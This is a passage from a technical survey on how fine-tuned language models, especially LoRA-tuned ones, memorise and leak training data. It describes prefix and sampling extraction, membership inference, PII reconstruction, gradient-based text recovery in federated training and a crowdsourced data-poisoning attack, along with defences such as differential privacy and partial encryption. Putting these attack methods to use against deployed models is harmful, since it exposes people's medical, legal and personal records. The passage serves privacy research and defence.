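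In a free-sampling test, the tester gives the model an empty or nearly empty prompt, generates many texts and searches the training data for matches. In a prefix test, the tester prompts the model with the opening of a training record and checks whether it produces the rest.

Sampling freely and prompting with the start of a text can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose a tuned model opens a text with "Juliana came in on" once in 100,000 attempts, but continues those words with "3 May with a fever" 90% of the time. In 1,000 free samples, the complete note has less than a 1% chance of appearing. A tester who supplies the first four words and always takes the most likely next token gets the rest every time.

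Free sampling can also find text that a prefix test misses. If 20 notes begin with "The patient was admitted with", a test that always takes the most likely token will give the same continuation for all of them, so it can find at most one of the 20 endings. Repeated sampling could produce several.

A prefix test assumes that the attacker already holds part of a record. This is a much stronger assumption than in free sampling, where the attacker knows nothing about the records, but it is realistic for forms and letters that always start the same way.

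### Free samples from GPT-2

The most favourable results for LoRA come from free sampling. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, on scientific papers published after GPT-2's release. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA, training for ten passes over the data. To study duplication, they replaced some papers with extra copies of others, keeping the total number of samples constant. At 20-fold duplication, the model therefore trained on each remaining paper 200 times.

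They then generated 1,000 texts from each model and ran a plagiarism detector on them. The detector uses a search engine to retrieve the most similar training documents, then checks each text for copied passages, paraphrases, and condensed or expanded versions of their ideas. With 20-fold duplication, it found paraphrases in more than half of the texts from the fully tuned version of the smallest GPT-2. With LoRA, the rate stayed near zero for every model size and duplication level.

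These rates measure the share of generated texts that repeat training data, not the share of training texts that leak. A model that wrote out the same paper in 500 of 1,000 samples would score 50% but leak only one paper. A model could also score zero because it never produced a paper during sampling, even if it would complete many of them when given their true openings. Wang and Li's sampling settings make such misses more likely. At each step, they kept only the 50 most likely tokens, then narrowed those to the likeliest ones that together made up 90% of the probability, so a rare name may never have been available as an opening word.

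A looser measure gave a similar result. Wang and Li turned each generated text into a vector and compared it with the training texts, treating a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of memorisation. The fully tuned models produced near-perfect matches once each training text appeared at least five times. With LoRA, most scores were around 0.4 to 0.5 when each text appeared 20 times. When Wang and Li used LoRA to tune Llama 3.1 8B on conversations between patients and doctors, fewer than five generated texts scored above 0.8.

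However, the similarity score probably reflects general style and subject as well as memorization. On the same medical conversations, LoRA-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B had a lower median score than the untuned model, although tuning on a text should not make a model memorize less of it.

The GPT-2 results on the medical test provide little evidence about whether LoRA protects privacy without hurting performance, because neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA improved performance much. ROUGE-L, on the 0-to-100 scale, was 8.1 before tuning. With 10,000 training conversations, it was 8.4 after full fine-tuning and 8.2 after LoRA.

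### Medical records with the opening supplied

In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) prompted models with true prefixes and found that LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten but did not eliminate it.

Their federation had three clients, each with a different collection of medical questions and answers. They mixed in records from i2b2, a set of 1,304 clinical records about 296 patients, and repeated 30% of these records ten times. The clients trained for five rounds, with one pass over their data per round, so the federation trained on each repeated record 50 times.

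To test a model, they gave it 10, 50, 100, 200 or 500 tokens from a record and checked whether the next 50 tokens it generated matched the original exactly. The target 50 tokens were the same for every prompt length, so no prompt length could score better because its target was easier to predict. They also counted close copies, defined as continuations with a BLEU score above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

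Bossy and colleagues measured memorisation in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral v0.3 7B. LoRA at rank 16 lowered memorisation in all four compared with full fine-tuning, by a large factor for Llama 2 7B and by much less for Mistral. Longer prompts and repeated records increased memorisation under both methods. Although federated training normally reduces memorisation, full fine-tuning still led to what they call "alarmingly high rates of memorization".

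The protection had little effect on accuracy. After five rounds, LoRA was 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points behind full fine-tuning on the three Llama models and 0.6 points ahead on Mistral.

Further tests, in which one party held all the data, suggest that LoRA's benefit varies widely. On legal documents, LoRA cut the BLEU-based score for Llama 3.1 70B from 0.55 to 0.17. On financial documents, it cut that model's score only from 0.55 to 0.50, but cut the smaller Llama 3.2 3B's score from 0.51 to 0.11. Bossy and colleagues suspect that their default settings did not suit the 70B model on the financial data. If so, an organisation that uses LoRA with default settings might get much less than a tenfold reduction.

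They suggest that Wang and Li found almost no copying under LoRA because GPT-2 models are small. Model size can be only part of the explanation, since the largest GPT-2 has more weights than Llama 3.2 1B, which did memorise some records under LoRA. The difference between sampling freely and prompting with true prefixes seems at least as important.

### How much the rank matters

Bossy and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.2 3B at six LoRA ranks, again with all the data in one place. The table shows the share of records for which the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly, and the model's accuracy on medical questions.

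| LoRA rank | Records included once | Records repeated ten times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37.4% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

Raising the rank from 16 to 64 increased exact copying of repeated records about 68-fold and left accuracy unchanged. Bossy and colleagues lowered the learning rate as the rank rose, which should have reduced copying at high ranks. A higher rank also helps the span check, so keeping the rank low protects against both copying and the span check.

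The exact-match figures understate what an attacker could read. At rank 16, counting close copies raises the share for repeated records from 0.3% to 6.2%.

Zhang and colleagues' re-test of ReCIT, which used rank 64, fits this pattern. LoRA cut recovery by only about a third against their prompt-only attack on the Enron emails.

Nobody has established why a low rank reduces copying. Bossy and colleagues discuss two explanations from earlier work. One is that a low-rank update keeps the few directions of change that help with many texts and drops the minor ones, which may carry the details of individual records. The other is that training with LoRA resembles full training with noise added to the gradients, with more noise at lower ranks. A lack of space is unlikely to be the reason, since even a single rank-16 pair has room for thousands of short sentences.

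### Older evidence on adapters

An earlier comparison, which did not include LoRA, found no such advantage for PEFT in general. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-2 in four ways: updating the whole model, updating only the output layer, and training bottleneck adapters with reduction factors of 2 and 16.

One of their measures was a membership test that compared each text's probability under the tuned model with its probability under the original GPT-2. They set the threshold so that at most 10% of texts outside the training set would count as training texts, so random guessing would identify about 10% of the real training texts.

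The other measure, exposure, estimates how easily an attacker could guess a planted secret. They inserted 50 copies of "the secret number is 940955" into the training data and ranked all million six-digit numbers by their probability under the tuned model. Exposure is

log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank of the true number)

A number ranked first has an exposure of about 20, and each one-point drop doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The table gives exposure for models tuned on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and membership results for models tuned on Wikipedia.

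| Trained part of GPT-2 | Weights trained | Exposure | Guesses needed, approximately | Training texts identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 124.4 million | 7.0 | 7,700 | 19.2% |
| Output layer only | 38.6 million | 12.0 | 240 | 81.6% |
| Adapters, reduction factor 2 | 7.1 million | 12.4 | 190 | 16.8% |
| Adapters, reduction factor 16 | 0.9 million | 4.5 | 43,000 | 15.2% |

Tuning only the output layer led to by far the most leakage in the membership test, although it trains less than a third of the weights. The location of the trained weights therefore seems to matter as well as their number. Mireshghallah and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning and adapters offered comparable trade-offs between privacy and performance.

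Adapters look less safe when measured by exposure. The wide adapter, with a reduction factor of 2, was about as bad as output-layer tuning and far worse than the narrow adapter. Chen and colleagues' gradient attack also worked very well at that setting, so wide adapters look like a poor choice against both kinds of attacker.

Wang and Li reached the opposite conclusion about tuning near the output, finding almost no copying. They trained the last two Transformer blocks as well as the output layer, and they looked for copied text instead of testing membership. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

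### Detectable without being repeatable

A training text can leave a clear trace in a model that would almost never write it out. If tuning raises the average probability of each token in a 30-token note from 5% to 10%, the probability of the whole note rises about a billionfold, which a membership test can easily detect. But the chance of generating the note from scratch is still one in 10³⁰.

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) measures traces of this kind. Its attacker can inspect both a released LoRA model and the public base model. The paper combines fifteen membership tests, several of which use the base model as a reference.

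Comparing against the base model helps because some texts are predictable for reasons unrelated to tuning. Suppose a common sentence has a loss of 2.0 under the base model and 1.9 under the tuned one, while a private note goes from 4.0 to 3.0. The common sentence looks more like training data if we consider only the tuned model's losses. But the note's loss fell by 1.0 and the sentence's by only 0.1, which suggests that the note was in the tuning data.

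Ran and colleagues reported an AUC (also called AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1) on Llama-2 of 0.765 for news articles, 0.721 for assistant conversations and 0.775 for medical exam questions. They chose training settings that avoided overfitting, which makes this stronger evidence than a result from a heavily trained model. An earlier study found that LoRA resists membership tests, which they attribute to that study using only one attack.

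All nine of their target models used LoRA, so these figures measure the risk under LoRA but don't compare it with the risk under full fine-tuning. They are compatible with Bossy and colleagues' results, because LoRA can make a model much less likely to reproduce a patient's record and still let someone who already has the record find out that a clinic trained the model on it.

### What makes a comparison fair

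The studies differ in how hard they trained each model, as well as in what they measured.

| Study | Learning rate | Training | Performance of the methods compared | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | The same for every method | 10 passes, with texts repeated up to 20 times | Full fine-tuning somewhat better | Free samples |
| Bossy and colleagues | Tuned for each method | 5 rounds, with some records repeated 10 times | Within about two points in federated training | True prefixes |
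| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Three rates for each method | Up to 20 passes | Similar for most methods | Membership and a planted number |
| Ran and colleagues | LoRA only | Settings that avoid overfitting | LoRA only | Membership |

LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Bossy and colleagues searched between 0.00005 and 0.001 for LoRA and between 0.00001 and 0.0005 for full fine-tuning. Wang and Li used 0.0002 for both, which probably trained the full model harder. Some of the difference they attribute to LoRA may therefore come from the learning rate.

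Llama 3.1 8B shows how much the learning rate can matter. When Bossy and colleagues searched for a good rate, the model either memorised heavily and lost accuracy, or kept its accuracy and memorised nothing. They left the model out of their later experiments because a comparison at any one of these rates would have been misleading.

More passes over the data also increase memorisation, even after they stop improving the model. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a phase when performance on new text stayed level while the membership test identified more and more training texts. A study that trains every method for the same number of passes may measure one method during this phase and another before it. Ran and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier attack because its target models had been trained for ten passes and were easy for almost any membership test.

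The fairest comparison is between models that perform equally well. Bossy and colleagues tracked Llama 3.2 3B during training and found that LoRA memorised less than full fine-tuning at similar accuracy. This is the best evidence that LoRA's advantage does not come simply from learning less. The result covers one model, with records repeated ten times.

Full fine-tuning may not be the relevant alternative in practice. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) excludes it on the grounds that developers rarely use it for large models, and compares LoRA and output-layer tuning with methods that train only a prompt. Bossy and colleagues, however, consider full fine-tuning and LoRA the most widely used methods. An organisation that would have used LoRA anyway needs to know how often its own model repeats a record, which it can't learn from a reduction relative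 to full fine-tuning.

### Recovering a named person's details

An attacker who wants one person's address only needs to recover that part of the record. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tried to recover the city, email address and date of birth of people named in the training data. To build that data, they added invented identities to medical and legal questions from Reddit, along with tasks that use those identities, such as drafting an email to a doctor.

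The COVA attack starts from a prompt such as "The date of birth of [name] is" and searches for likely answers. A standard search may discard "12/3" early because "12/1" is more likely at that point, even if "12/31" would have been the best complete date. COVA keeps a larger pool of partial answers and lets more of them reach full length.

For cities and dates, COVA then corrects for answers that are common anyway. It scores each candidate C as

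log p(C | prompt with the name) − log p(C | "The date of birth is")

with a similar general prompt for cities. The subtraction resembles Contrastive Decoding Diffing, but it uses a second prompt instead of the base model. The attacker still needs token probabilities.

The table shows the share of details that appeared among 50 guesses from Qwen2.5-7B on the medical data. The first figure in each cell is for the untuned model, which had not been trained on data about the invented people, and the second is for the tuned model.

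| Detail | Attacker knows only the name | Attacker has the record with personal details removed |
|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% → 15.7% | 8.0% → 22.6% |
| Email address | 7.9% → 15.9% | 9.0% → 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 2.6% |

Some email addresses are easy to guess from a name, and some cities are common, so only the increase in correct guesses after fine-tuning counts as leakage. When the attacker had only the name and five guesses, fine-tuning raised the share of correct email addresses from 2.5% to 4.6%. An attacker would still usually be wrong and might not know when they were right.

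Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a summary of the person's symptoms, tuning changed the share of email addresses the attacker found in five guesses by −0.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5 3B, +4.8 for 7B and +13.8 for 14B.

Furukawa and Oprea used full fine-tuning, so these rates do not apply to LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash may be an exception, because they tuned it through an API and such services can train adapters internally. With only names and 50 guesses, the attack found 13.2% of email addresses after tuning, up from 5.5% before.

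### Contributing data to extract other people's

Some companies collect fine-tuning data from the public, which lets an attacker influence the training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) examines an attacker who contributes a few examples and later queries the finished model to recover questions other people submitted. The attacker sees only the model's text output and does not know which base model the company used.

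The attacker contributes two exchanges to the training data. The first is an ordinary question with its answer. In the second, the prompt asks for a question on the same topic, such as a maths question about matrices, and the reply repeats the question from the first exchange. The second exchange teaches the model to respond to such requests with questions from its training data. After training, the attacker requests questions on hundreds of topics, with an average of 100 attempts per topic.

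Adding 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 genuine ones raised the share of other people's questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word. With Qwen2.5-14B and a set of maths problems, the share rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B and a set of maths and coding problems, it rose from 1.9% to 5.9%. The untuned models produced almost none of these questions, so fine-tuning caused some leakage even without poisoning.

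The attack was weaker when a company collected conversations with its own chatbot, because the attacker then controlled only the prompts. With 100 poisoned examples, recovery from Qwen2.5-14B was 3.5% in this setting, compared with 8.4% when the attacker wrote both the prompts and the responses.

The poisoned examples are hard to filter out because they look like normal requests for practice questions. The best of four detection methods caught 39% of them, and almost two-thirds of the examples it flagged were not poisoned.

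Furukawa and Oprea appear to have used full fine-tuning, since the training settings they list include no LoRA rank or adapter size. A LoRA-tuned model would probably learn to supply questions on request easily, because that is a general behaviour. It might memorise fewer genuine questions, but this remains untested.

### Snapshots from earlier rounds

In federated training, each client can save the shared model after every round and prompt all the saved copies. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2026), found that some intermediate copies leak more than the final model. Over 200 rounds, the exposure of private strings rose when the client holding them took part, fell between those rounds and kept falling after that client's last round.

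Bossy and colleagues found that memorisation rose steadily until the last round, but the two results are compatible. Their three clients took part in every round, so the model kept training on the same records. In a large federation where the server picks a few clients each round, a record may go unused for many rounds while training on other people's data overwrites what the model memorised from it.

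Rashid and colleagues' attacker is another client who knows the standard wording around a secret, such as "Your verification code is". The attack has three steps:

1. Find the rounds in which a victim took part. Training on phone numbers, passwords and similar strings changes the feed-forward layers of the last few blocks unusually strongly. The attacker looks for this pattern by comparing each saved copy with models tuned with and without made-up secrets.
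2. Enlarge those changes in the saved copy, which makes the secrets more likely and has little effect on ordinary English.
3. Prompt the altered copy with the standard wording and keep the three most likely continuations.

This attack recovered up to 63% of the private strings without interfering with training. An attacker who also sent altered copies back to the server as its own updates recovered up to 71%.

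Rashid and colleagues describe the attack for models whose feed-forward weights change during training. If LoRA is applied only to the attention layers, those weights stay frozen, and the attacker would have to look for a similar pattern in the adapter. Bossy and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer, so their feed-forward layers did change, though only through low-rank updates. PEFT also greatly reduces the storage needed to keep the copies. Bossy and colleagues' clients exchanged 130 times less data with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so a curious client could store 130 rounds of adapters in the space of one full model.

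## Defences and what they cost

A client can alter or encrypt the update it sends, and whoever runs a finished model can limit what its answers reveal. Most published defences weaken particular attacks, while differential privacy offers a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. However, the noise it requires makes training less effective.

### What differential privacy guarantees

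Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect what an attacker sees. Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, give the standard definition. Take two training sets, S and S′, that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr(result from S is in E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from S′ is in E) + δ

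The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for failure. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) advises keeping δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

Suppose an attack would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing Juliana's phone number if the model had never trained on her message. With ε = 1, training on the message can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ. With ε = 10, the limit is 2.2% plus δ, which is weak protection for a phone number. A long note is much harder to guess. If the attack's chance were one in 10³⁰ without training on the note, ε = 10 would still keep it below one in 10²⁵, plus δ.

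The differential privacy guarantee survives any further computation on the result, so an attacker cannot weaken it with a better search or language model. But privacy budgets add up across analyses of the same data, so every training round uses some of the budget. The protection each person gets also depends on what counts as a record. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) counts each document as one record, which suits data where each document belongs to a different person. If one patient appears in ten notes, a budget of 1 per note becomes a budget of 10 for that patient.

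### Clipping and noise on adapter gradients

The usual method is DP-SGD, which changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the adapter weights separately for each text.
2. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, shrink the gradient to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry, and divide by the batch size.

Clipping limits how far one text can move the sum, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The number σ is the noise multiplier. For LoRA, *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clips the gradients for A and B in each pair together, based on their joint length.

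Clipping alone does not hide the text. In the four-word example, the gradient of A for "fever cough" has the columns (2, 1, 2, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), with a joint length of 3.74. Clipping to a length of 1 gives (0.53, 0.27, 0.53, 0.27) and (0.27, −0.27, 0.27, −0.27). In both columns the first number still equals the third and the second still equals the fourth, so the span check finds both words until added noise breaks these equalities.

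PEFT suits this method because frozen weights need no noise. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, while clipping limits each text's contribution to C. For the matrix with d = 4,096, a rank-16 LoRA pair has 128 times fewer trained weights than full fine-tuning, so the noise vector is about 11 times shorter.

LoRA also creates a problem, because the model multiplies its two noisy matrices. If training adds noise E to A and F to B, their product becomes

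(A + E)(B + F) = AB + AF + EB + EF

The last term contains only noise. Freezing A removes the last two terms, at the price of a less flexible adapter.

The privacy guarantee depends on who adds the noise. If each client clips its gradients and adds noise before sending them, the guarantee holds even against a malicious server, since no choice of model weights can push a clipped gradient beyond the clipping bound C. If the server adds the noise after receiving the gradients, the guarantee holds against other clients and later users of the model, but not against the server. Adding noise at the clients reduces accuracy more, because when 100 clients each add the full amount, the noise in their sum is ten times as large as if the server had added it once.

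### What private LoRA costs

*JUMP* (2026) measures this drawback in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The models it compares were all trained on the same scientific papers with rank-1,024 LoRA. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token, so lower is better.

| Privacy budget ε | Perplexity on new text | AUC of the membership attack |
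|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 4.66 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 7.05 | 0.520 |
| 10 | 7.89 | 0.514 |
| 1 | 18.67 | 0.502 |
| 0.01 | 55.77 | 0.529 |

A privacy budget of 20 brought the attack close to chance but raised perplexity by half. Stricter budgets damaged the model much more without visibly weakening the attack further.

The formal guarantee at ε = 10 is much weaker than the measured protection. Ignoring δ, a budget of ε caps the AUC of any membership attack at e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The cap is 0.73 for ε = 1 and 0.99995 for ε = 10, which would permit an almost perfect attack. The low score in the table shows only that this particular attack failed. At ε = 0.01, the cap is 0.503, so the measured 0.529 presumably reflects chance or some difference between the two sets of texts. *JUMP* also uses an approximation in its privacy accounting and warns against treating its results as a certification.

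In tests on ordinary language models, loose budgets were also enough to stop known membership attacks. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports AUCs near 0.5 for a one-billion-weight Llama model with rank-32 LoRA and a budget of 10. With Llama-2, Ran and colleagues found that lowering the budget from 10 to 0.1 gave little extra protection, while even a budget of 10 noticeably harmed the model. Training with differential privacy took 7 to 31 times as long as training without it.

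Some of the harm is avoidable. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* stresses the need for very large batches, because step 3 divides the noise by the batch size. Its training setup also raises LoRA's scaling factor, which multiplies AB, from 32 to 512, so the adapter has more influence without extra noise on its gradients. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) freezes the classification layer because noise easily disrupts its few weights. In the paper's tests with RoBERTa on four language tasks, the choice of LoRA variant affected accuracy most at ε = 1 and less at ε = 3.

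### Whether LoRA is private by itself

LoRA starts from random numbers, so it might not need added noise. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2024), in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, treat LoRA's low rank as a source of noise in the gradients and prove a privacy guarantee for the variant that freezes the matrix A.

Hu and colleagues dispute this. With A frozen at random values, B changes by −ηAᵀXᵀG in one step of plain gradient descent, so the full weight matrix changes by

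−η AAᵀ(XᵀG)

The random matrix AAᵀ scrambles the ordinary gradient XᵀG. This could give differential privacy under certain conditions if the gradient had only one column. But a layer's gradient has many columns, all multiplied by the same AAᵀ, so an attacker can learn about AAᵀ from some columns and use it to read the others. Hu and colleagues prove that without added noise, some pairs of datasets that differ in one record produce results that never coincide, so no finite ε is possible. The proof also covers the first step of standard LoRA.

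They confirmed this with 2,000 trials on small images. An attacker who had chosen the target record and knew all the other training records could detect whether the target was present with an AUC of at least 0.996 at every rank from 16 to 512. This rules out a general privacy guarantee, but real attackers rarely know so much, so the result is compatible with the much lower scores that Ran and colleagues found for LoRA without added noise.

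In federated fine-tuning, there is a simpler objection. The server sends out A, so A's values are not random to the server at all.

Once a client adds noise, however, a low rank can strengthen the privacy guarantee. A random subspace of r dimensions captures on average r/d of the squared difference that one record makes, or 0.4% at r = 16 and d = 4,096. Hu and colleagues can therefore prove a smaller ε than for full fine-tuning with the same noise. Their proof adds the noise before the projection, whereas standard private LoRA adds it afterwards. In their image tests, the method beat ordinary DP-SGD at small privacy budgets but not at larger ones. A malicious server could cancel the benefit by choosing a matrix A that captures the record it is targeting.

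### Noise and pruning against UTR

Noise can defeat an attack without guaranteeing privacy. In one test, rounding gradients to 16 bits stopped DAGER, but TIGER still recovered nearly all the text. Testing against a single attack therefore gives only a rough idea of how much noise a client needs.

Chen and colleagues tested UTR, their attack on bottleneck adapters, with a clipping limit of 1 and several noise multipliers. They also tested gradient pruning, which sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero.

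| Defence | Setting | BERT, ROUGE-1 | GPT-2, ROUGE-1 | Qwen, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.01 | About 100 | About 100 | About 100 |
| Noise | 1.5 | About 15 | About 13 | About 0 |
| Noise | 2.0 | Under 2 | Under 2 | About 0 |
| Noise | 3.0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Pruning | 90% | About 65 | About 65 | About 60 |
| Pruning | 99% | About 25 | About 25 | About 26 |
| Pruning | 99.9% | Under 5 | Under 5 | Under 5 |

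The paper's text is inconsistent with its table on the noise levels. In the text, the fall below 2% comes at a noise level of 1.0 and complete failure at 1.5. The paper has no results for levels between 0.01 and 1.0, where a usable compromise might lie.

Chen and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that noise strong enough to stop UTR makes the model unusable. They measured BERT's accuracy at only two noise levels, getting 81.2% at 0.0001 and 69.2% at 10. The second level is more than three times what is needed to stop the attack. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, noise multipliers from 0.36 to 1.0 gave privacy budgets from 3 down to 1 on SST-2, so a multiplier near 1 is not unusual in private training. How much it harms the model depends heavily on the batch size.

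Their setup also has the server add the noise to the clients' combined gradients, although the server is the assumed attacker. A dishonest server could read the gradients before adding the noise. The results are relevant to a real deployment only if the clients add the noise themselves.

Pruning offers no comparable guarantee even when the client does it, because the largest entries can still identify a word. In the "fever cough" example, pruning 75% of the gradient leaves one column, (2, 0, 2, 0), which is twice the vector for "fever".

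A structural change, using adapters with a depth of three, reduced UTR's recovery by about 10% for batches below 64 and about 80% for larger ones.

### Noise, clipping and pruning against MineGrad

MineGrad was harder to stop with noise or pruning. Sami and colleagues report that it recovered text with high accuracy under noise with standard deviation up to 1, and that pruning 99% of the gradient had no effect. The planted model makes nearly all the other LoRA gradients zero, so pruning mostly removes zeros.

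The noise levels in this test and the UTR test are not comparable because Chen and colleagues clipped gradients to a length of 1 before adding noise, while Sami and colleagues tested noise and clipping separately. For a 16-token text, MineGrad's constants imply that each targeted column of the gradient has a length of about 400, so noise of 1 per entry is small by comparison. Clipping the whole gradient to 1 would shrink the column at least 400-fold, and the same noise would then hide the word it encodes.

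MineGrad failed when Sami and colleagues clipped gradients to 1 without adding noise, and they suggest that clipping may be the better defence. A server could probably adapt, because if clipping only shrinks the gradient, the server can work out the original scale from the large position marks it planted. A client would be much safer using both clipping and noise, but Sami and colleagues did not test that combination against MineGrad.

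### What larger batches guarantee

Larger batches often make reconstruction harder, and Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems about why. They first prove that when an update contains fewer numbers than the batch's inputs, other, slightly different inputs also fit it. At d = 4,096, a 30-token text has 30 × 4,096 = 122,880 input numbers. An update to 64 LoRA pairs of rank 16 has 64 × 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 8,388,608 numbers, so the theorem applies to batches of 69 or more such texts.

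This protects text much less than it seems to, because the other inputs may be extremely close to the true ones. An attacker who finds one of them and looks up the nearest token for each vector could still recover every word.

The second theorem concerns how close the attacker can come. Zhang and colleagues define leakage as 1 minus the average distance between the reconstructed and true inputs, divided by the largest possible distance D. A leakage of 1 means perfect recovery. For a batch of M texts, with probability at least 1 − 1/M,

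leakage ≤ 1 + c√((ln 2 + ln M) / 2M) − (a / 2D)Δ

Here Δ is the average distortion that the defence adds to the gradient. The constant a relates distances between gradients to distances between inputs, and c limits how much changing one text can affect the average reconstruction error.

If c = 1, the middle term is 0.42 for a batch of 8 and 0.15 for a batch of 128. Leakage can never exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if the distortion term is larger than the middle term. Larger batches therefore need less distortion for the bound to be useful. Without distortion, the bound never falls below 1, so increasing the batch size alone gives no guarantee against leakage.

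The theorem also assumes that the attacker's search converges at a certain rate, that the distortion exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of local epochs, and that c does not grow with the batch. Zhang and colleagues did not verify the last condition for the attacks they ran, which targeted images. They state that the bound does not prove a steady fall in actual leakage. Attacks on text support this caution, since ReCIT's recovery fell as batches grew but remained substantial at a batch size of 128.

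### Encrypting part of a LoRA update

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted updates without reading them. Encrypting everything is slow, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SHE-LoRA*, encrypt only part of the input-side matrix A. The method works in four steps:

1. Each client scores the rows of A, one for each coordinate of the input vector, by the size of their weights and of the inputs they multiply.
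2. The server combines the clients' choices into a shared selection. A special encryption shows it how the choices rank but hides which rows they are.
3. Each client moves the selected rows to one end of the matrix, encrypts them and sends the rest openly.
4. The server averages the open and encrypted parts separately, and the clients decrypt the result and rebuild their LoRA matrices.

Liu and colleagues ran DAGER against OpenLLaMA-3B at rank 256. On the easier of two film-review datasets, encrypting one row lowered the attack's ROUGE-1 score from 90.3 to 66.4 for a batch of four, and from 81.0 to zero for a batch of eight. They report that the attack failed entirely when more than 0.125% of the rows were encrypted.

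Hiding so little is surprisingly effective. If the server knew which coordinate was missing, it could drop it from every token's embedding and run the span check on the rest. In the "fever cough" example, dropping the fourth coordinate leaves the columns (2, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 1). "Fever" and "cough" still pass the check, and "rash" and "pain" still fail.

The protection therefore seems to depend on hiding the row's position. If only one of 3,200 rows is encrypted, a server could try every position. DAGER does not do this, so its failure is weak evidence that the protection would stop an attacker who does. The server also receives B's gradient unencrypted, so whenever it knows A, it can run a weaker check on the reduced vectors.

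Liu and colleagues conclude that SHE-LoRA protects far better than differential privacy. But their comparison used noise of only 10⁻⁷, following a test in the DAGER paper, and they mention no clipping or privacy budget. The comparison shows that very weak noise protects poorly, which is also true of UTR at a noise level of 0.01.

SHE-LoRA is designed to protect against a server that follows the protocol. All clients share one key, so if any client gives it to the server, the server can decrypt everyone's encrypted rows. Clients can also decrypt the averaged adapter, and the method does not protect a finished adapter that is released unencrypted.

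Encrypting only some of the parameters gave accuracy comparable to that of methods without encryption, but computation and traffic both grow with the encrypted share. In a five-round test on OpenLLaMA-3B, encrypting 10% of the parameters took 262 seconds and produced 1.9 GB of encrypted data. An older method, MaskCrypt, took 15,375 seconds and produced 5.3 GB.

### A provable limit on extraction

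A model's owner can also limit what users extract with prompts. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) proposes SCP-Δr, which splits the training data in two and tunes a separate model on each half. Only one model is tuned on each record, so a combination that stays close to both models should not repeat it.

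Suppose the first model has memorised the next digit of Juliana's phone number and gives it a probability of 91%, with 1% for each other digit. The second model was not trained on the number and gives every digit 10%. An older method, CP-Δ, takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each digit and rescales the results to total 100%. The memorised digit still gets 53%, because its high probability in the first model left only 1% for each of the others.

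SCP-Δr first divides each probability by that model's typical probability, the geometric mean over all tokens. In the first model, the memorised digit scores 58 and each of the others scores 0.64. In the second, every digit scores 1. SCP-Δr then takes the smaller of each digit's two scores and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the memorised digit a probability of 15% and each of the others about 9%.

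The method also smooths the tuned models before combining them. It keeps each model's scores for the ten tokens where tuning matters most and replaces the rest with the base model's scores, which removes most traces of rare training tokens.

The guarantee compares two protected models, one trained on the target text and one trained without it. For a token the method has smoothed, the first model's probability is at most 1.053 times the second's, multiplied by the ratio of their typical probabilities. Segal and colleagues expect that ratio to be small for most prompts but do not prove it. The limit applies to one token after one prompt, so an attacker can still accumulate information from many answers, whereas differential privacy limits the total.

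The guarantee also requires that no sensitive record, or close equivalent, appears in both halves. A patient with notes in each half would break this condition. Splitting the data by patient would help, though other people's records could still contain duplicates.

In the main tests, Segal and colleagues tuned two seven-billion-parameter models. To encourage memorisation, they ran five passes over the training data in the test with planted random words and 50 in the others. The table shows results for the version that smooths towards the base model.

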